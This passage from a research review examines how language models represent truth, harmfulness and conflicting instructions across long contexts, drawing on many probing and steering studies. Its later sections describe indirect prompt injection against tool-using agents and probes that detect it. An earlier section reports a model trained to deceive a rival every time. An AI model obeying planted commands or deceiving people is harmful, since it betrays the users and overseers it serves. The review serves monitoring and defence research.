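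where $h$ is the hypothesis and $q^{+}$ is the premise called "correct". A score of 1 then means that an error is as large as the effect of a relevant premise.

Two of these scores measure the effect of premises that should make no difference, one made of random characters and one on an unrelated subject. For the science questions in the table, the scores were 1.04 and 0.90, so irrelevant text moved the estimate about as much as relevant text did. Training the probe with premises present lowered the scores to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large. In a 5,000-token guide, a probe's score for one sentence could depend heavily on unrelated sentences before it.

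The last two scores set conflicting expectations for denied premises. If the model accepts what is stated in the text, a supporting premise should stop supporting the hypothesis once it is labeled incorrect. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, labeling it "correct" or "incorrect" should make no difference. A probe can meet both expectations only if it ignores premises entirely.

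Calling the premise incorrect removed most of its effect for science questions, so the estimates mainly followed the text, but it removed none of the effect for pictures. The model had never seen the pictures and had no assessment of its own, so this looks more like a failure to register the denial. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B followed the text's assertions more closely in its later layers than the base version did.

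Schouten and colleagues then intervened on the premise. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, they moved the states at the word "correct" and the period after it along the truth direction toward "false", by the average gap between true and false statements. They left the prompt's wording unchanged and measured the effect on the hypothesis.

This is close to the ideal test of whether a model uses a recorded judgment, because it changes a judgment about the premise without deliberately changing the premise's content. The hypothesis comes later, so the change can reach it only through attention to the altered positions.

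The results fit the recording view. Estimates fell for hypotheses that the premise supported and rose for those it contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points, whereas adding a supporting science premise raised the smaller model's estimate by 28 points, so the truth direction probably accounts for only part of a premise's effect.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about the guide. First, the altered token was the word "correct", so the direction might represent the text's label for the premise rather than the model's own judgment, and the guide doesn't label its claim about Sydney correct or incorrect. Second, the outcome was a probe's estimate along the same direction, not an answer from the model. The experiment shows that a truth-like signal at one position can influence a similar signal a sentence or two later.

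### What context does just before an answer

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how context changes the truth direction as a whole. They studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using four datasets covering fact-checks, film synopses, legal documents and passages that agree or conflict with what a model learned in training. They instructed each model to support a statement in one prompt and to refute it in another, with and without a relevant passage. They saved the state at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its reply.

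For each statement, the truth vector $v$ is the state before a true completion minus the state before a false one. The researchers compared the vector with context, $v_c$, to the vector without it, $v_n$:

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{v_c\cdot v_n}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_n\rVert},\qquad r=\frac{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}{\lVert v_n\rVert^2}.$$

The angle $\theta$ measures how far context rotates the vector, and $r$ shows whether context pushes true and false completions further apart. The angle was close to 90° in early layers and smallest in the middle ones, around layer 15 in the two larger models. It then leveled off or grew again. In the last layer, $r$ ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 and was usually above 1.

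Passages that contradicted a model's knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. In the two smaller models, relevant text differed from random text mainly in how much it lengthened the vector.

These measurements may reveal little about truth. For any one statement, both vectors come from the same pair of instructions, to support it and to refute it. If a true statement had been false, both vectors would change sign, and the angle and the ratio would stay the same. The measurements therefore show how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, which may or may not involve a judgment of truth.

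They also come from the last position before the reply, so they can't show whether the model retrieved a stored judgment or formed a new one. Adarsh and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. The changes did not consistently track changes in the probability of answering "True" or "False".

### Factuality can flip during a conversation

The largest changes appear in conversations where a model takes on a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fed Gemma 3 27B prewritten conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. At various points the researchers added a yes-or-no question with either answer, and read the state at the word "Yes" or "No". A factuality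 probe $\phi$ gave each question $q$ a margin,

$$m(q)=\phi(q,a^{\text{factual}})-\phi(q,a^{\text{nonfactual}}),$$

which is positive when the probe scores the factual answer higher. They added up the margins over all questions on a topic.

After a short warm-up in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the probe's margin turned negative even for basic science. The probe might have been tracking which answer was expected rather than which was factual, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to its training data.

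The new probe still flipped on questions about the conversation's topic, where its margin became negative over each conversation, while its margin on general questions stayed positive. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. In a staged argument about consciousness, the representations switched back and forth as the model spoke for each side. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little.

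These results don't show that the model revised what it had stored about earlier text. Each measurement came from a new question and answer at the end of the conversation so far, and the cached states before it stayed the same. The switching in the argument is hard to explain if later positions only copy a single verdict. It fits the on-demand and local views better, with the model judging each answer in light of the role it is playing. Lampinen and colleagues favor a role-play explanation over a change in the model's knowledge, although they did not trace the mechanism. Posing a question may also shift the representations.

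A model can still encode the truth when a probe's output flips. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. After training, Gemma-2-9B deceived the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

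With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them could have learned either. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than a judgment. Opposite-day examples help separate truth from the expected answer in a similar way, but one such prompt can't rule out every other correlate that a long conversation might reverse.

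Steering can go wrong for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for steering the model's answers to questions about chakras. When the prompt contained only the question, adding the direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the conversation about chakras, adding it made the model more likely to answer "No". For the conversation about consciousness, its effect changed little.

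### When a passage turns out to be fiction

Suppose tokens 1,000 to 1,400 of the guide describe a volcanic eruption that destroyed a port in 1911. The model has no prior information about the port and treats the passage as fact. A note at token 2,000 identifies the account as coming from a novel, and at token 3,000 a user asks whether the eruption really happened.

In a standard transformer, the note can't change the cached states of the passage. The correction has to sit at the note or after it, and the model has to connect it with the right passage. A truth probe would give different results depending on where it reads:

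| Position | What the state can reflect | What a truth probe would probably report |
|---|---|---|
| The passage, tokens 1,000 to 1,400 | The passage and the text before it | The same score as before the note |
| The note, from token 2,000 | The passage and its new status | "True", because the note is itself a true sentence |
| The claim as repeated in the question, after token 3,000 | The passage, the note and the question's wording | A lower score if the model applies the note |

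A probe that reads only the positions in the original passage would suggest that the model treats the eruption as fact, even if the model goes on to answer correctly that it is fiction. Reading only the note could also mislead, since an ordinary truth probe scores the note itself and not the passage it refers to. Probing both the passage and the question could give a high score at the passage and a low one at the question. These scores would be consistent, because each reflects what the model had read by that point, but averaging them would obscure the correction.

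Even the score at the question may stay high. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary facts also gave high scores to facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". If the model represents the eruption as true in the novel, a similar probe could score it as true even if the model has understood the text correctly. The estimates that Schouten and colleagues measured also hardly changed when a prompt labeled the description of a picture incorrect.

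Two conversations from Lampinen and colleagues are partial parallels. In one, a user asked for a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and the factuality of related questions barely changed after the model supplied it. The request identified the text as fiction from the start, so there was no earlier judgment to revise. In the other, about chakras, the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers. This moved the margin back toward the facts but did not make it positive again. A late correction seems less effective than an early label, although the two conversations differ in much more than timing.

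In behavioral tests, models also correct too much. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), Park, Lim and Choi asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models first chose correctly every time. The researchers then withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed B, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised this to 74.5%.

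The models often seem to have rejected a conclusion when only a reason for it was withdrawn. CodeLlama's "remove tag" caused a similar kind of error with objects in boxes, because it applied to an object wherever it was. In the guide, the note might lead a model to also reject a true statement about the port that another passage supports.

Park and colleagues tried to find out which earlier text the models used by preventing the last token of the prompt from attending to parts of it. When the answer should have stayed the same, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, while blocking the model's previous answer raised it by 0.9 points. This suggests that the models used the evidence again rather than their previous answer, which would favor the on-demand view. But the pattern did not hold on three other reasoning tasks, and information from the blocked text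 could still have reached the last token through other positions.

A better experiment would put the claim in a long document and the question at the end, and include the note in only some versions. Researchers would change only the truth signal at the claim, replacing it with the signal from a run in which an earlier sentence makes the same words false. If this changed the answer when the note was absent, the model would be using a judgment it had recorded unprompted. If it also changed the answer when the note was present, the old judgment would still influence the model after the correction. Reading the same signal on the neutral tokens in between would test the local view. The intervention by Schouten and colleagues comes closest, but their premises were only a sentence or two from the hypothesis, and the prompt had already called each one correct or incorrect.

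## Where is harmfulness recorded, and how far does the signal reach?

A chat model can usually ignore a false sentence in a travel guide, but it has to comply with or refuse every request it receives. Training for that choice rewards assessing each request for harm, even when nobody asks for an assessment. We'd therefore expect a harm signal to be easier to find than a falsehood signal. But harm and refusal usually occur together, so a probe trained to detect one may be detecting the other.

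### Harm at the end of a request, refusal just after it

Chat software adds *template tokens* after the user's message to mark where it ends and the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. The model can use the entire request at both positions.

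To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used cases in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At each position, they checked whether the model's state in these cases was closer to its states for harmful requests it refused or for harmless requests it accepted. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded, but at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused.

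Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at neighboring positions and found that the states for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction. Within a few tokens, then, harmfulness was no longer the main difference between the states. The local view would explain this if the signal fades once the model has settled on a response. However, comparing whole states mostly picks up the largest differences, so a weaker harmfulness signal could persist at the template tokens.

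The grouping at the last template token could also reflect a judgment of harm, if the model accepted some harmful requests because it misjudged them as harmless. To test this with steering, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

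Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A harmful request now called for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word of refusal. Their worked examples came out as follows:

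| Request | Without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the models' verdict on the request. The refusal direction led to "No" in both rows, even where that meant denying that a bomb could cause harm, so it seems to promote words of refusal. The test is weakened by using "No" as the answer for a harmless request, because "No" is also a word of refusal. If the refusal direction also made the cake seem more harmful, its push toward "No" could hide the change. Neutral answer labels such as A and B would avoid this problem.

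The harm signal also remains when a model loses its tendency to refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) covers twelve models with about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an average AUROC of 0.982, and removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 relative to the instruction-tuned versions. The signal was nearly as clear in the base models, so it does not seem to come mainly from refusal training.

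In the four instruction-tuned models, the harm direction from the request's tokens was about 73 degrees away from the direction at the last template token. Removing the template direction barely affected detection from the request's tokens. This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues found, but it doesn't locate the harm signal as precisely. Llorente-Saguer took the highest value of each hidden-state entry across all the tokens, so the result can combine information from many positions.

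The same study shows that punctuation can mislead a probe that reads the end of an instruction. In one widely used collection, every harmful request ended with a period, while almost none of the harmless requests in another collection did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes. If the requests in other studies differ in this way, punctuation could produce some of the grouping at the last token of the instruction, but it would not easily explain why steering made a model say that baking a cake could cause harm.

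Harm and refusal also look more separate at some layers than at others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. In the same model, Mohammad and Bayazıt (*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, 2026) found almost no harm signal at the last token in roughly the first eight of 32 layers. The signal then rose steadily for harmful requests but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones.

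Mohammad and Bayazıt think that early layers process the wording of a request and later layers process its intent. But attention brings information from the rest of the request to the last token gradually, so the rise may partly reflect when information about harm reaches that token, rather than when the model first recognizes the harm.

### A signal about a word or a judgment about a request

In the request "How do I kill a Python process?", the model's state at "kill" can reflect only that alarming word and the few words before it, so the model can't judge the request until it reads "process". A probe that gives "kill" a high score is responding to the word, and the score would be much the same in a request about killing a person.

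A researcher can distinguish a signal about alarming words from a judgment about the request by keeping those words and changing what the user is asking for. Only the judgment should change. The Tylenol prompts came close to this test, since the "terrified" signal rose when only the dose changed.

Maps of probe scores at each token show both kinds of signal. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained separate probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 types of harm, from employment scams to weapons. On a prompt written to include several of these harms, the probe for employment scams gave high scores to phrases such as "confidential company databases" and "collect sensitive information". Those phrases sound harmless in many settings, so the probe may have detected their role in the request.

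The words that scored highest across 300 other prompts are less encouraging. For employment scams, they included "say", "top" and "stopped". Weapons and data theft shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Probes that had learned what distinguishes weapons requests from data theft requests should not share so many top-scoring words.

With only ten harmful prompts of each type, the probes were unlikely to learn which words were incidental. Their average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out prompts of the same kind to 65% on new datasets. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a study of another open model, similarly warns that superficial cues in wording or structure can inflate scores on familiar data.

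The colors on such maps can mislead too. Shah and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt and layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Every map therefore has at least one bright red word, even when the prompt is harmless. The colors show which words scored highest within a prompt, but not whether those scores were high overall.

Relying on isolated words causes problems in specialist fields, where experts use the same terms as people with harmful aims. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes raised false alarms on harmless biology and chemistry because a few high-scoring tokens dominated the result. Earlier work had added harmless specialist text to the training data without solving this, so they changed how the probe combines its scores during training.

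If $z_t$ is the score at token $t$, their method first averages each run of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest results:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k},\qquad z_{\text{text}}=\frac18\sum_{t\in T_8}\bar z_t .$$

Here $T_8$ contains the positions where the eight highest-scoring windows end. A harmful text gets a high score only if several of its windows score high, and a harmless text gets a low score only if even its most suspicious windows score low. During training, He and colleagues also penalize uneven scores among the suspicious-looking windows of harmless texts. They don't apply this penalty to harmful texts, where the evidence may be in several places.

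At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 35.55% more of the harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. This suggests that much of the useful signal extends beyond single words. However, the windows overlap, so eight neighboring ones span only 23 tokens and share nine, and a single extreme token among those nine could raise all eight. A long, harmless text about toxins could also contain sensitive terms in many windows, so evidence across a segment is not the same as a judgment about what the user wants.

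The best evidence of such a judgment is Llorente-Saguer's test of the probes on 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The probes distinguished these prompts from each of three sets of harmful requests with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. A detector that relied on alarming words would probably have done much worse.

### Harmful sentences among many harmless ones

In most of these experiments, the whole prompt was a short request, and the model began its reply a few tokens later. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested what happens when harm makes up a small part of a longer text. They gave three models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sentences came from collections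 of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

The models could recognize most of these sentences when shown them one at a time. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hate speech and 98% of the toxic comments, though it also flagged many harmless sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser then fixed the number of harmful sentences in a list, from 10 to 100, and added harmless ones to bring the total to as many as 200. As the list grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences (recall), and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful (precision).

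The fall in recall is more informative than the fall in precision. Precision would fall even if the model judged every sentence exactly as before, because more harmless sentences produce more false alarms. Suppose a model always catches 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If ten sentences are harmful, its precision is 90% in a list of 20 and 32% in a list of 200. Its recall would be 90% in both lists, so a drop in recall means that the model handles the harmful sentences differently.

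The instructions came before the list, so the models could judge each item as they read it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the instructions first and had Llama-70B pick words from short lists, it stored a flag on each matching item. If the smaller models did the same here, either the flags became less reliable in longer lists or the models became worse at using them.

The models increasingly picked the wrong sentences, but they flagged about the right number. When Llama 3 saw the sentences in the hate-speech collection separately, it called 71% of them harmful, although only 38% were. In long lists, the share it flagged was close to the true share. Naming roughly the same number of sentences each time would not explain this, because the flagged share also followed the true share when Ghorbanpour and Fraser raised it from 5% to 50% in lists of fixed length.

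A model that flags 20 sentences in a list with 20 harmful ones has the right total even if only 12 of its choices are correct. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but doesn't give it enough evidence to identify which ones. The model may keep rough information about the whole text but lose the link between each judgment and its sentence number. A probe for the overall amount of harm might then do well on a text even if the model could not find the harmful sentences in it.

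*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured a similar fall over much longer texts. It tested 15 *guardrails*, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on harmful passages surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall on harmful texts fell from 76% to 25%. One guardrail lost 15 percentage points and another lost 86. Recall on safe texts barely changed.

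The drop in recall came mostly from the harmless text and only partly from length. When Chen and colleagues filled the text with copies of the harmful passage instead, average recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a loss of 51 points with harmless text.

### Three explanations for a missed harm

When a model misses harmful material in a long text, it may have recorded no judgment, recorded one but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved one without acting on it. As Llorente-Saguer notes, we cannot tell from a model's output whether it failed to recognize harm or recognized it and failed to refuse.

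To find out, researchers could put the same passage in a short text where the model catches it and a long text where the model misses it. They would probe the end of the passage and the last position before the reply, then intervene in the run on the long text:

| Explanation | Harm signal at the passage | Harm signal just before the reply | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recorded no judgment | Absent | Absent | Replacing the passage's states with those from the short text |
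| The model recorded a judgment but did not retrieve it | Present | Absent | Making the final position attend more to the passage |
| The model retrieved the judgment but did not act on it | Present | Present | Strengthening the refusal or "unsafe" signal |

The short text is an important control because, if the on-demand view is right, the passage may never carry a harm signal, even when the model detects the harm. A missing signal in the long text would then not explain why the model missed the harm there. Each position also needs its own probe, because the harm directions at the request and at the template tokens differ. Since a linear probe can miss a signal, the intervention results should count for more than the probe scores.

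Chen and colleagues' results mostly point to a failure of retrieval. In six guardrails, attention from the final position to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew, and their preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. Showing the guardrails only the harmful passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing them an equal amount of the harmless text lowered it to 24.0%.

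However, removing the other text both helps retrieval and changes the states at the passage, which depend on everything before it. Thousands of words of Wikipedia could have weakened the harm signal there. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second intervention by increasing the final position's attention to the passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favored it. Multiplying this attention by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in random heads slightly lowered recall.

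The states at the passage contained enough information for the guardrails to catch some of the cases they had missed, so retrieval was at least part of the problem. The gain from more attention was much smaller than the 22 points from showing the passage alone. Other heads may account for the difference, or the passage's states may have been worse in the long text. More attention would also help if the guardrails were retrieving the harmful words and judging them at the end, so the result doesn't show that they had recorded a judgment.

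For short requests, a failure to act on the harm signal is more plausible. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the harmful requests their models accepted still had a harm signal at the end of the instruction, and that training models to accept harmful requests left this signal largely unchanged. But the signal was a few tokens before the position that determines the reply, so the model might instead have failed to carry it that far.

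In other cases, the signal appears only once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful replies and found a harm signal there, even for some requests that had shown none. A monitor that read only the end of the request would have missed these cases. But the reply contains harmful text, so the signal may come from the model's own words rather than from the user's request. One could check by blocking attention from the reply to the request and seeing whether the signal remains.

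## Is a conflict between instructions marked when it is read or settled just before the reply?

Suppose a company's chatbot has a *system message*, a block of standing instructions that the model reads first, and this message ends at token 40 with "Answer only in English". At token 900, the user writes "Answer in French". The model can't obey both. Under a convention called the *instruction hierarchy*, the model should follow the system message. A similar problem arises when a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a command to delete a database. The email is only material to summarize, so the model should not carry out the command. Planting a command this way is called an *indirect prompt injection*.

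Studies of these cases often conflate three signals. A *conflict signal* indicates that two instructions are incompatible. An *authority signal* indicates how much weight the source of an instruction should have. An *outcome signal* indicates which instruction the model will follow. The model could mark the system message as authoritative by token 40, but it can't register the conflict before the second instruction appears at token 900, and it needs the outcome only when it starts to reply. It could therefore record authority while reading and settle the outcome just before replying, much as models encode harm at the end of a request and refusal a few tokens later.

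### Predicting which instruction wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "reply in JSON" (a data format) and "reply in plain English". A program could check which instruction each reply followed. Given only one of the instructions, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system and user messages disagreed, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

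To measure the effect of authority, the researchers also put both instructions in the user message. Moving the first one to the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often.

They then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which side the reply would follow from the state at the last token of the prompt. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe based on the difference between the average states for each outcome reached 0.81, and logistic regression reached 0.92. A third probe, which adjusts that difference for how the states vary within each outcome, reached 0.97.

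A baseline classifier scored 0.80 without using the hidden states. Its only inputs were the pair of instructions in the prompt, the phrasing of each message and which instruction was in the system message. It did well because some conflicts nearly always go the same way. A probe could do equally well by recognizing the topic of the conflict, without detecting any decision, so the score of 0.81 is hardly evidence of an outcome signal. The score of 0.97 is much better evidence because it is 17 points above this baseline.

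Even that gap may overstate the evidence from the probe, because the baseline adds up a separate contribution from each feature and can't use combinations of them. Suppose a model favors plain English over JSON, whichever message specifies it. The model then follows the system message when it specifies plain English but not when it specifies JSON. Neither the pair of instructions nor their order alone predicts which message the model follows, but a probe could read the combination from the hidden state.

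Probe accuracy can be misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes remained accurate at the positions where they were trained, but those trained at the end of the system message fell to near chance elsewhere. The model's state at the end of the system message cannot reflect the conflict, so a probe that predicts from there which instruction will win must be relying on the system message alone, for example on which instruction it contains.

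The probes also transferred poorly between categories of instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, average balanced accuracy was 0.68 within a category and 0.50 across categories. They may have learned separate cues for each kind of conflict rather than a general signal that the user is winning.

To test for a causal effect, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. They averaged the logistic regression directions for the four and added the result to the hidden states at layer 12. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%, so even the best predictor of an outcome can have little effect on it.

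Some of the changes were superficial. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the user message required the past tense. The steered model switched to the future tense, which the checking program counted as following the system message. The researchers also steered during generation, so their results can't show where in the prompt an outcome signal forms.

### Authority from a role or from social status

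*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between sources of different social status. In the social conflicts, the user message contained both instructions and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B used the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would follow the higher-ranking source, the lower-ranking one or neither.

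The probes scored above 0.89 on every kind of conflict. Their scores rose sharply through the early layers and leveled off near layer 10 of 32. Zeng concludes that the model quickly forms a representation of its decision, where "quickly" refers to depth in the network. All the readings come from the last token, so they can't show whether the model had already represented the conflict hundreds of tokens earlier.

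The scores are also hard to interpret because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUROC, which lets a probe score well by learning only how common each outcome is. Suppose a model follows one source in 80% of prompts, the other in 15% and neither in 5%. A classifier that assigned these probabilities to every prompt would score about 0.88. Zeng's probes therefore need an input-features baseline even more than Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes do.

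The probe directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another, but the direction for system-user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to all of them. A monitor trained on one kind of conflict might miss the other. Prompt layout could explain part of the difference in direction, since only the system-user prompts put the instructions in separate messages.

Zeng also estimated how far attention to each instruction directly raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token. The two instructions pushed the score in opposite directions in 26% of system-user prompts and 16% of majority-minority prompts. In these cases, the system instruction supported the chosen token only 11% of the time, while the majority's instruction did so 72% of the time. So the last position was drawing directly on the text of both instructions, as the on-demand view predicts. This method doesn't count information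 that reaches the last position through other tokens, so it could miss a recorded judgment.

### Commands inside documents

To detect injections, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's state before and after it read a document. If $x$ is the user's task and $d$ is the document, their linear probe received the difference

$$\Delta=h(x,d)-h(x),$$

where $h$ is the state at the last token of the input. Across six models, the best layers distinguished documents with inserted instructions from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The test included kinds of attack that were absent from the training data.

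However, the researchers had also asked the model to list all the requests it was about to carry out, which could have prompted it to look for instructions. When they repeated the test on Mistral 7B without this request, the probe still scored 0.999 at layer 15. So by the end of the input, the model's state reflects an inserted instruction even if nobody asks about it.

They also tracked how the state of Mixtral 8x7B changed as they added the document one word at a time. Its distance from the state for the original task began to rise where the inserted instruction started and kept growing as the instruction continued. This is some of the best evidence on timing, but the detector they used here was trained with the listing request, so the rise may show when the model could report a new task rather than when it marked one unprompted.

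The detector's signal seems to depend on whether the model treats part of the document as a task. Distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the inserted instruction, so the detector did not seem to measure the outcome. It was also not merely detecting commands in the text. When the task was to summarize old conversations full of requests, a strong warning to ignore those requests cut the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean documents.

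Later studies distinguish more carefully between noticing an injection and obeying it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from just before the reply to detect whether a model had encountered an injection. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) report that these probes scored 0.959 to 0.976 on Qwen3-8B, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed scored 0.825 to 0.891. In 47% of the 634 injected turns that the exposure probe flagged, the model explicitly recognized the risk but failed to defend against it.

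Gupta and Tembey also compared five detection methods on the same prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a probe trained to detect injections separated failed attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.898, but successful attacks with only 0.637. A method that measures how far attention shifts away from the user's task was better at detecting successful attacks (0.949) than failed ones (0.691). Both methods read the last position of the prompt, so position doesn't explain the difference. A blatant injection may be easy both to notice and to resist. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, which could account for some of the gap.

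There is better evidence that models encode authority at the instruction. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell placed identical text inside the tags that mark different roles, such as system, user and tool, and trained probes to recognize the role. Because the text was the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers applied the probes to injected text, they found that the model represented the text as coming from the role it imitated. Gupta and Tembey report that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the injected text as least like a user's message, and 70% when it scored the text as most like one. This fits the view that models record authority as they read, but it doesn't show that the model had noticed a conflict.

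At the other extreme, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, wait until the model has finished its reply. Their detector joins the state at the final token to the average state over the reply, giving a vector $v$. A small network $f$ turns this vector into an energy score,

$$E(v)=-\log\sum_k\exp f_k(v),$$

and training pushes the score up for replies that break the system message's rules. At a threshold that caught 95% of violations in Mistral-7B, the detector wrongly flagged 2.67% of compliant replies for familiar kinds of conflict and 16.59% for new ones.

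By this point the outcome is visible in the text, so the detector can't show when the model reached it. The detector may also have learned the easier task of telling prompts with two instructions from prompts with one, because the normal examples in the main dataset left the user message empty.

### What the last position leaves unsettled

All three views predict a signal of the outcome just before the reply, so finding that signal with a probe at the last token doesn't show where the model first detected the conflict.

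A model's ability to report a conflict doesn't show when it identified the conflict either. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B a system message that required English and a final message that asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% to zero as the number of harmless exchanges between the two messages rose from one to eight. Yet the model detected the conflict almost perfectly when asked about it directly. It could have recorded the conflict when it read the final message and failed to act on it, or compared the instructions only when asked.

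The study that comes closest to locating the signal is by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*. They studied AI agents that encounter injected commands while using tools such as email. By comparing runs in which the attack succeeded with runs in which it failed, they found a direction associated with success. They then reduced the component along that direction at different positions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 20:

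| Position | Probe AUROC | Attacks that succeeded after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84% |
| Injected command | 0.842 | 28% |
| Last token before the next action | 0.972 | 31% |
| Random token in the context | 0.504 | 83% |

The probe was most accurate at the last token, but editing what the model stores at the injected command was at least as effective as editing the last token. The stored information therefore affects the model's behavior, but it isn't necessarily a judgment about authority or conflict, because the edit may have only weakened the command.

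The random tokens are a poor test of whether the signal persists, because some may have come before the injected command. The edit also removed only the part of the component that exceeded its average on harmless prompts, so it may have changed nothing at many random tokens. A proper test would need neutral text that always follows the second instruction.

### A test position by position

One test could use four prompts, in which the system message and the user message each ask for either English or French. The user then pastes in a thousand tokens about hotels and trains before asking a question. The instructions conflict in two of the four prompts, and each instruction appears equally often with and without a conflict. A classifier that adds up the input features would therefore score 50%, so a linear probe that did much better would have to be using a feature that combines the two instructions.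 To check whether this feature is a general conflict signal, researchers could test the probe on other kinds of instruction, such as limits on length.

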